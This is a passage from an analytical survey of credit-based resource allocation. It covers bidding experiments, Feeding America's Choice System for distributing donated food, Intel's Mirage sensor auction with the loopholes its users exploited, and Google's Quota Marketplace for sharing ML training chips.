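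Overbidding did not always hurt the player who did it, and some of the top performers overbid in low-value rounds. Underbidding in high-value rounds was more clearly harmful, and most of the participants who did worse than random allocation had made that mistake.

Participants whose bids were within one credit of the equilibrium on average achieved nearly the full equilibrium gain. Those about two credits away achieved roughly half, and in most treatments even those three credits away gained something. But only 29 of the 400 participants were within one credit, and 25 of those were in treatments with just two possible bids.

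Participants showed little sign of learning during the game. The median participant gained 11 per cent in the first 25 rounds and 12 per cent in the last 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Training or motivation may matter more. In a separate test with values of 1 or 5 and free bidding, 28 graduate students from a game theory class had a median gain of 37 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the online participants. The students' median is slightly above the average gain under the first-best, which is possible because it summarises individual results in a small sample. The students differed from the online participants in many ways, so their higher gain does not prove that a short training course would help other users.

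### What the treatments changed

Restricting people to two possible bids made no detectable difference to efficiency. The median group gained 6.5 per cent with two bids and 6.9 per cent with free bidding. The restriction made the distribution of bids steadier from round to round, so participants faced more predictable competition. It might reduce efficiency if values could take more than two levels, because two bids cannot express finer differences in need.

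Groups with rare but very high values gained more, with a median of 9.1 per cent compared with 5.2 per cent for the other groups. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.076), and the groups with rare high values also had more to gain. Both kinds of group achieved a similar share of the possible gain. Groups with rare high values and two possible bids did best, perhaps because it was easiest for them to choose when to bid.

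With five groups per treatment, the group-level tests could detect a difference only if nearly every group in one treatment outperformed nearly every group in the other. The experiment therefore cannot rule out moderate effects of the bidding rule.

### Who pays for mistakes

The consequences of a mistake depend on whether a budget limits people's claims, and Kaplan and Ruffle's original game had no such limit. A subject who always enters against a partner using the best cutoff gains 0.36 points per round and reduces the partner's earnings by 0.64. The partner then does better by always entering too, which leaves each with 1 point per round, compared with 1.44 if both had used the cutoff. In the experiment, subjects who always entered earned slightly less over the 80 rounds than those who used the best cutoff, and 13 per cent less when numbers were hidden.

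Under a quota, a badly timed "high" report mainly hurts the person who makes it. Suppose one of Engelmann and Grimm's subjects saves a "high" report in a round worth 60 pence and uses it later in a round worth 30 pence. On average, the subject loses 30 pence in the first round and gains 15 in the second. Opponents still face the same number of "high" reports, so on average they lose nothing.

Credits should offer similar protection, since nobody can keep outbidding others without running out of credits. The karma experiment partly supports this. People who bid close to the equilibrium did nearly as well as the theory predicts, even though most of their opponents made larger mistakes. But only a few people bid this way, and some of their gains may have come from opponents who had stopped playing.

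The quota experiment closed 74 per cent of the gap and the karma experiment less than 20 per cent, but this does not show that quotas are better. Engelmann and Grimm's subjects played in a laboratory, and their quota matched the true frequency of high values exactly. The karma participants played online under time pressure, and their mechanism did not rely on knowing that frequency. Testing both mechanisms on the same people would show how much of the difference is due to the rules.

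### Conditions that remain untested

The longest of these experiments lasted 80 rounds, while many of the theoretical guarantees become useful only after thousands of rounds. Over that many rounds, people might learn to bid better, or they might lose interest and let software decide for them.

Participants in each treatment had equal entitlements and drew their values from the same known distribution. No participant had to work out how their needs compared with a 10 per cent share, and no planner had to set a quota from uncertain data. Only two people competed for each item.

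Collusion was also unlikely in these experiments. Subjects in the quota and karma experiments met a random partner each round and could not communicate, so a group could not coordinate its claims against an outsider. Such coordination would be possible in a department where the same labs share a telescope for years.

None of the three experiments tested promised utility, audits or the safe strategies that protect an agent against hostile rivals. Without any advice, Kaplan and Ruffle's subjects came close to the simplest of those strategies, which is to request the item only in one's favourite rounds, but they knew that their values ran from 1 to 5 with equal odds. It is harder for a lab to decide in March whether tonight is one of its best nights of the year if it doesn't know how its values are distributed.

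## Systems in use at food banks and on shared computers

Feeding America, a charity that supplies food banks across the United States, has used a credit auction to allocate donated food since 2005. Companies give it about 300 million pounds of food a year, mostly in truckloads, and it distributes the food free to about 210 regional food banks.

Feeding America previously used a queue. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, explains that the charity offered each load to the food bank that had received the least food relative to the number of poor people in its area. The food bank had four to six hours to answer and lost its place in the queue even if it refused. On average, food banks received about the same weight of food per client. But Feeding America supplied only a quarter of their food and knew little about the rest, so it could offer potatoes to a food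 bank in Idaho that already had a warehouse full of them.

Selling the loads for money would have shown which food banks wanted them most, but those in wealthier areas could have outbid the others. Feeding America therefore worked with a group of food bank directors and economists, including Prendergast, to design the Choice System, an auction with its own currency.

### Bidding for truckloads with shares

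The Choice System works as follows:

1. Feeding America gives each food bank an initial budget of credits, called shares, in proportion to the need in its area.
2. It offers about 50 truckloads each weekday and holds sealed-bid auctions at noon and 4 pm.
3. The highest bidder for each load wins, pays its bid and covers the cost of transport.
4. At midnight, Feeding America returns all the shares spent that day to the food banks, again in proportion to need.

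If food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, a food bank with 2 per cent of the total need gets 200 of them, whether or not it bought anything. This closely resembles the version of karma in which what the winners spend is shared among all agents, and *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* cites the Choice System as a working example. The system was still holding two auctions a day in 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food*.

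Feeding America also issues more shares when the supply of food grows. This keeps prices roughly constant, so food banks can use past prices to decide what to bid. Prendergast argued for second-price auctions, which would have required less strategic thinking, but others in the group preferred the clarity of having winners pay what they bid.

Food banks can also bid below zero, down to −2,000 shares, and so receive shares for taking a load. Donors want to clear unwanted food from their warehouses quickly, and under the queue the charity had to press food banks to accept it. Food banks received shares for taking 11 per cent of loads in the first two years, a figure that fell to 5 per cent by 2010.

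Several rules protect smaller food banks. Bids are sealed, so a large food bank gains nothing by having someone watch the auction until the last minute. Food banks with below-median need can borrow shares without interest to afford an expensive load, then repay them from their nightly allocations. Food banks can also bid together and split a truckload.

Food banks needed time to learn to use these options. In the first 18 months, 4 per cent of winning bids used borrowed shares, compared with about 11 per cent from 2008 to 2011. Joint bids made up only 1 to 2 per cent of winning bids, but they accounted for half of the wins of the five food banks that used them most. Feeding America also offered to bid on behalf of food banks, but they used this service only when a director was on holiday. It set up a committee to hear appeals for extra shares, but nobody appealed.

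### What food banks chose to buy

The queue had treated every pound of food alike, but prices varied widely in the 64,570 auctions held between 2005 and 2011. A food bank could buy 49 pounds of fresh produce for the price of one pound of cereal. Food banks already had plenty of produce from other donors, so an extra load was worth little to them.

Prendergast divides foods into cheaper and more expensive types, and food banks by whether they bought more or less of the expensive types than average. The table shows their average yearly purchases, adjusted as if both groups had spent their shares at the same rate.

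| Millions of pounds per year | Cheaper food | More expensive food |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix, as under the queue | 1.91 | 0.57 |
| Food banks favouring expensive food | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| Food banks favouring cheap food | 2.30 | 0.51 |

In practice, the food banks that favoured expensive food left more of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for the others. The other food banks ended up with 66 per cent more cheap food and 10 per cent more expensive food than they would have under an equal mix. Saving had the opposite effect in the scrip systems that Kash and colleagues studied, where hoarders left other agents short of currency because prices were fixed. Feeding America stops giving shares to any food bank that has accumulated 200,000.

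Prendergast calls the two groups "food rich" and "food poor", reasoning that a food bank with plenty of staples will look for cereal and pasta instead. This is plausible, but he infers it from what the food banks bought, because Feeding America had no data on their stocks.

Purchases varied much more over short periods. When Prendergast repeated the classification every two months, food banks in the group favouring cheap food bought 94 per cent more of it than under an equal mix, compared with 20 per cent over the whole period. He concludes that much of the system's value comes from meeting temporary needs, which also makes repeated allocation worthwhile in the theory. Some of the increase may be due to chance, because a food bank that happens to win several loads of produce in two months will count as favouring cheap food.

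### How large the gain was

Prendergast (2022) estimates in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* that the new allocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year. Food banks also chose loads closer to home, which saved another $16 million in transport. Small food banks obtained 72 per cent more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition, despite fears that large food banks would dominate the auctions.

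Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds, but it is harder to credit the auction with the whole increase. About 12 million pounds a year of the increase came from food banks, which can sell their own surplus through the system and keep the shares. Prendergast (2016), in a draft of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, says only that supply rose "around the time" the system began. Every food bank switched at once, so no group remained on the queue to show what donations would have been without the auction.

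In *Choice by Design*, Altmann uses winning and losing bids from 26,617 auctions between 2014 and 2017 to estimate what each food bank needed, then simulates the old queue. The Choice System's advantage over the queue is equivalent to 32.7 per cent more food. On average, 88 per cent of food banks do better under the Choice System, and none does significantly worse.

The simulation also shows that the queue performed badly because food banks took loads that others could have used better. A food bank that refused a load still lost its place and did not know when the next offer would come. Altmann estimates that food banks were about three times as willing to accept a load under the queue as under the Choice System.

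Bidding accounts for only part of the improvement. In Altmann's simulations, having food banks bid on each load as it arrives achieves 36 per cent of the total gain. Auctioning a whole day's loads at once adds another 48 per cent, because food banks can see everything on offer before they choose. The one-item model leaves out this second advantage, so the full 32.7 per cent gain does not measure how well credits reveal need.

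The estimate also depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. Altmann reports that the benefits were smaller in an earlier version of the model, in which food banks could not adjust their local supplies to their stocks. To compare food banks, Altmann assumes that unexplained differences in how much they value a load have the same spread at every food bank. A different choice of units could change the total, as with any sum of utilities without money.

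### How users gamed a sensor testbed

Researchers at Intel's laboratory in Berkeley shared 148 wireless sensors for experiments that lasted from an hour to more than a day. In December 2004, the laboratory began allocating the sensors through a credit auction called Mirage. *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2008) describes the design.

Each project had a bank account and could bid for a combination, such as any 64 sensors for four hours within the next day. An hourly auction accepted bids in order of price per sensor-hour, as long as enough sensors were free. Winners paid their bids, and the system shared the proceeds among all projects.

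Mirage also taxed savings above a project's normal balance at 5 per cent every four hours, to stop idle projects from accumulating credits. A project saving for a deadline a week away would keep about 12 per cent of its excess credits, before counting its share of the redistributed tax. The Choice System doesn't tax savings, so food banks can wait for the right load without losing shares.

*Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) analyses the system's first four months, in which 11 projects submitted 322 bids. Bids per sensor-hour varied by more than four orders of magnitude, and prices rose steeply before conference deadlines. If the bids even roughly reflected need, an allocation rule that ignored them would have lost a lot of value.

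At first, everyone could see the outstanding bids. Some users bid 1 or 2 credits when they saw no competition, intending to raise their bids if a rival appeared. But they rarely returned more than once to do so, and an auction could close before users had bid as much as they were willing to.

A more damaging strategy exploited the way Mirage sold time in advance. Mirage offered the next 72 hours, and before a major deadline users had booked all of them. New time then became available one hour at a time. A user who wanted 16 hours could get them after 16 new hours had opened, while a user who wanted 32 had to wait twice as long, and someone else might take the first half in the meantime. Shorter requests therefore won no matter how much users bid for longer ones. Users kept shortening their requests until winning bookings lasted only two hours, which was too short for some experiments.

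Banerjee and colleagues' auction for long requests avoids this problem by not allowing advance booking. Mirage kept advance booking but changed the rules on March 29, 2005. It hid outstanding bids and extended the window to 104 hours, but bookings still had to start within 72 hours. A 32-hour request could then compete for the same hours as a 16-hour one.

Four days later, a user found another loophole. Most users wanted all 97 sensors of the main type for large experiments before the deadline. This user split a request for the same 97 sensors into three bids:

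| Bidder | Sensors | Hours | Credits bid | Credits per sensor-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 97 | 32 | 1,590 | 0.51 |
| User, main bid | 40 | 4 | 130 | 0.81 |
| User, second bid | 24 | 4 | 5 | 0.05 |
| User, third bid | 33 | 4 | 1 | 0.01 |

The main bid had the highest price per sensor-hour, so it won. With 40 sensors taken, nobody who needed all 97 could use the rest, and the user's two tiny bids picked them up. The user got the whole set for 136 credits, or 0.35 per sensor-hour, which was less than the rival had offered. (Both papers print the rival's price as 0.0512, but 1,590 credits for 3,104 sensor-hours is 0.51.)

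Ng and colleagues propose allowing each user only one bid at a time, or replacing the simple ranking with a search for the best combination of bids. The attack would be impossible with a single item, because nothing would be left over to win with a low bid. A theorem proved for one item may therefore give no protection when users need many items together.

### Credits that nobody wanted to spend

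The same research group ran a similar auction, Bellagio, on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of computers for research. PlanetLab users automatically received an equal share of each machine's processing time and could spend credits to get more. The auction received only 23 bids before the group took it offline in the summer of 2005.

AuYoung and colleagues attribute this to the free alternative. The extra processing time was worth little to many users because their experiments were short of memory or disk space, and getting it meant waiting for an auction. On Mirage, bidding was the only way to get sensors, and people learned to do it. Even there, for one bid in ten, the user could not wait an hour for the next auction. The models assume that agents learn their values at the start of a round and can report them without effort, so they leave out both reasons for staying away from the auctions.

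### Training chips at Google

Google uses credits on a much larger scale to share the specialised chips on which its teams train machine-learning models. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system allocates several hundred thousand chips and has several thousand daily users. Previously, each business unit had a fixed pool of chips, which managers divided among teams every three or six months.

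Under the Quota Marketplace, the company gives each business unit a market weight, which sets its total purchasing power. The unit's managers give each team a steady income of credits. Issuing more credits does not increase the unit's purchasing power, because each credit buys less. For example, if a unit with a weight of 100 issues 1,000 credits an hour, each is worth 0.1 in the common currency, but if it issues 2,000, each is worth 0.05.

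Teams queue their jobs in order of priority, and software bids on the teams' behalf. A team can set a maximum price for a job, but most users keep the default settings. About once a minute, the system finds the price for each type of chip at which teams' demand matches supply.

Suppose three teams want 80, 60 and 40 chips, but only 100 are available. The teams bid budgets of 60, 30 and 30 credits. At a price of 1.2 credits per chip, they can buy 50, 25 and 25 chips, which uses up the supply. If another 50 chips become available, the price falls to 0.8 credits and the teams get 75, 37.5 and 37.5 chips, since the market treats chips as divisible. Nobody has to negotiate over the extra chips, and the same calculation applies when Google takes chips back.

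This system differs considerably from the one-item model. Teams compete for many units at once, can receive part of what they asked for, and may lose their chips halfway through a job. Managers decide how much each team's work matters to the company, whereas in the models such comparisons depend on the agents' own values or on fixed shares. Business units also pay real dollars for their market weights. The closest match to the model is within a business unit, where teams receive credits that they cannot cash in and must decide when to spend them.

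### What fuller use of the chips shows

Sivan and colleagues compare the marketplace with a conventional pool of similar size, looking at the same popular type of chip:

| Average share of chips | Quota Marketplace | Conventional pool |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 93% | 75% |
| In use for jobs with assigned priority | 87% | 42% |
| In use for leftover, unprioritised jobs | 6% | 34% |

The difference in total use is large and fairly easy to interpret, although Google did not assign teams to the two pools at random. The middle row is less informative. The marketplace continually assigns chips to whichever teams bid for them, so almost all its use counts as prioritised by design, whether or not the jobs are more valuable. The chips could all be in use but running less valuable jobs, just as a lottery in the running example never leaves the item unused but loses a quarter of the first-best value.

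Prices changed what teams used. When Google added a new type of chip to both pools, use in the marketplace kept pace with supply over ten weeks, while use in the conventional pool lagged well behind. Teams moved to the new chips because their prices were low, without instructions from management. In another case, the price of a new type rose until it nearly matched that of a comparable older one. Google could also lend reserve chips to the marketplace, since it could recover them within minutes. Over ten weeks, this added at least 25 per cent to capacity.

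However, teams lost chips in the middle of jobs more often than under fixed allocation. In about 10 per cent of cases, a team won enough chips across the company but could not get them in the location its job needed.

Sivan and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the market is Pareto efficient. The proof assumes that no team can affect prices. It also assumes that each team predicts its future demand and prices well enough to spend its budget optimally, but in practice teams do not know what they will need next month.

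They also describe two ways to cheat, but do not report that anyone at Google has used them. A business unit could issue many credits, let its teams save them, and then cut the issue sharply so that each saved credit becomes more valuable. With a weight of 100, cutting the issue from 1,000 credits an hour to 100 would make savings of 10,000 credits worth ten times as much. A team could also submit a job so large that enough chips are almost never free to run it. Its bid raises the price for everyone, but the team pays only if the job runs, a weakness that first-price auctions do not have.

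### What bids reveal about need

A researcher in the field, unlike one in a laboratory, sees only bids, and a low bid from a food bank could mean that it has a full warehouse, is short of shares, or expects a better load later. Altmann separates these explanations by looking at what happens after a win. A food bank that has just won a load is 35 per cent less likely to bid on the same type of food over the following days, but only about 3 per cent less likely to bid on other types. If the only reason for bidding less were a shortage of shares, bidding on both should fall by similar amounts.

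Needs therefore depend on earlier awards, which the i.i.d. model rules out. This makes taking turns more effective, because an agent that has just received an item tends to need the next one less. Local donations add another kind of dependence. Altmann finds that food banks go through long periods with full stocks, when they rarely bid, and long periods with low stocks, when they bid often. Guo and Hörner showed that such persistence can make promises of future items a weaker incentive. This may be less of a problem for shares, because food banks can spend them on many kinds of food and save them indefinitely.

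Food banks also seem far more selective than the online participants who overbid for items they hardly needed. The average food bank bids on only about 2 per cent of loads. But it has to collect and store whatever it wins, so it would turn down most loads even if shares were worthless, whereas the online participants risked only credits. The comparison therefore cannot show whether food bank staff manage a budget better or just have less use for the items.

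Researchers also cannot replay the same demand under different rules. AuYoung and colleagues point out that some Mirage users withdrew or repeated bids, and others may never have bid, so researchers cannot tell from the record what users would have requested under a simpler system. A planner could get better evidence by introducing credits at randomly chosen sites first. Neither Feeding America nor Google did this, and Bellagio's few bids came only from PlanetLab users who chose to try it.
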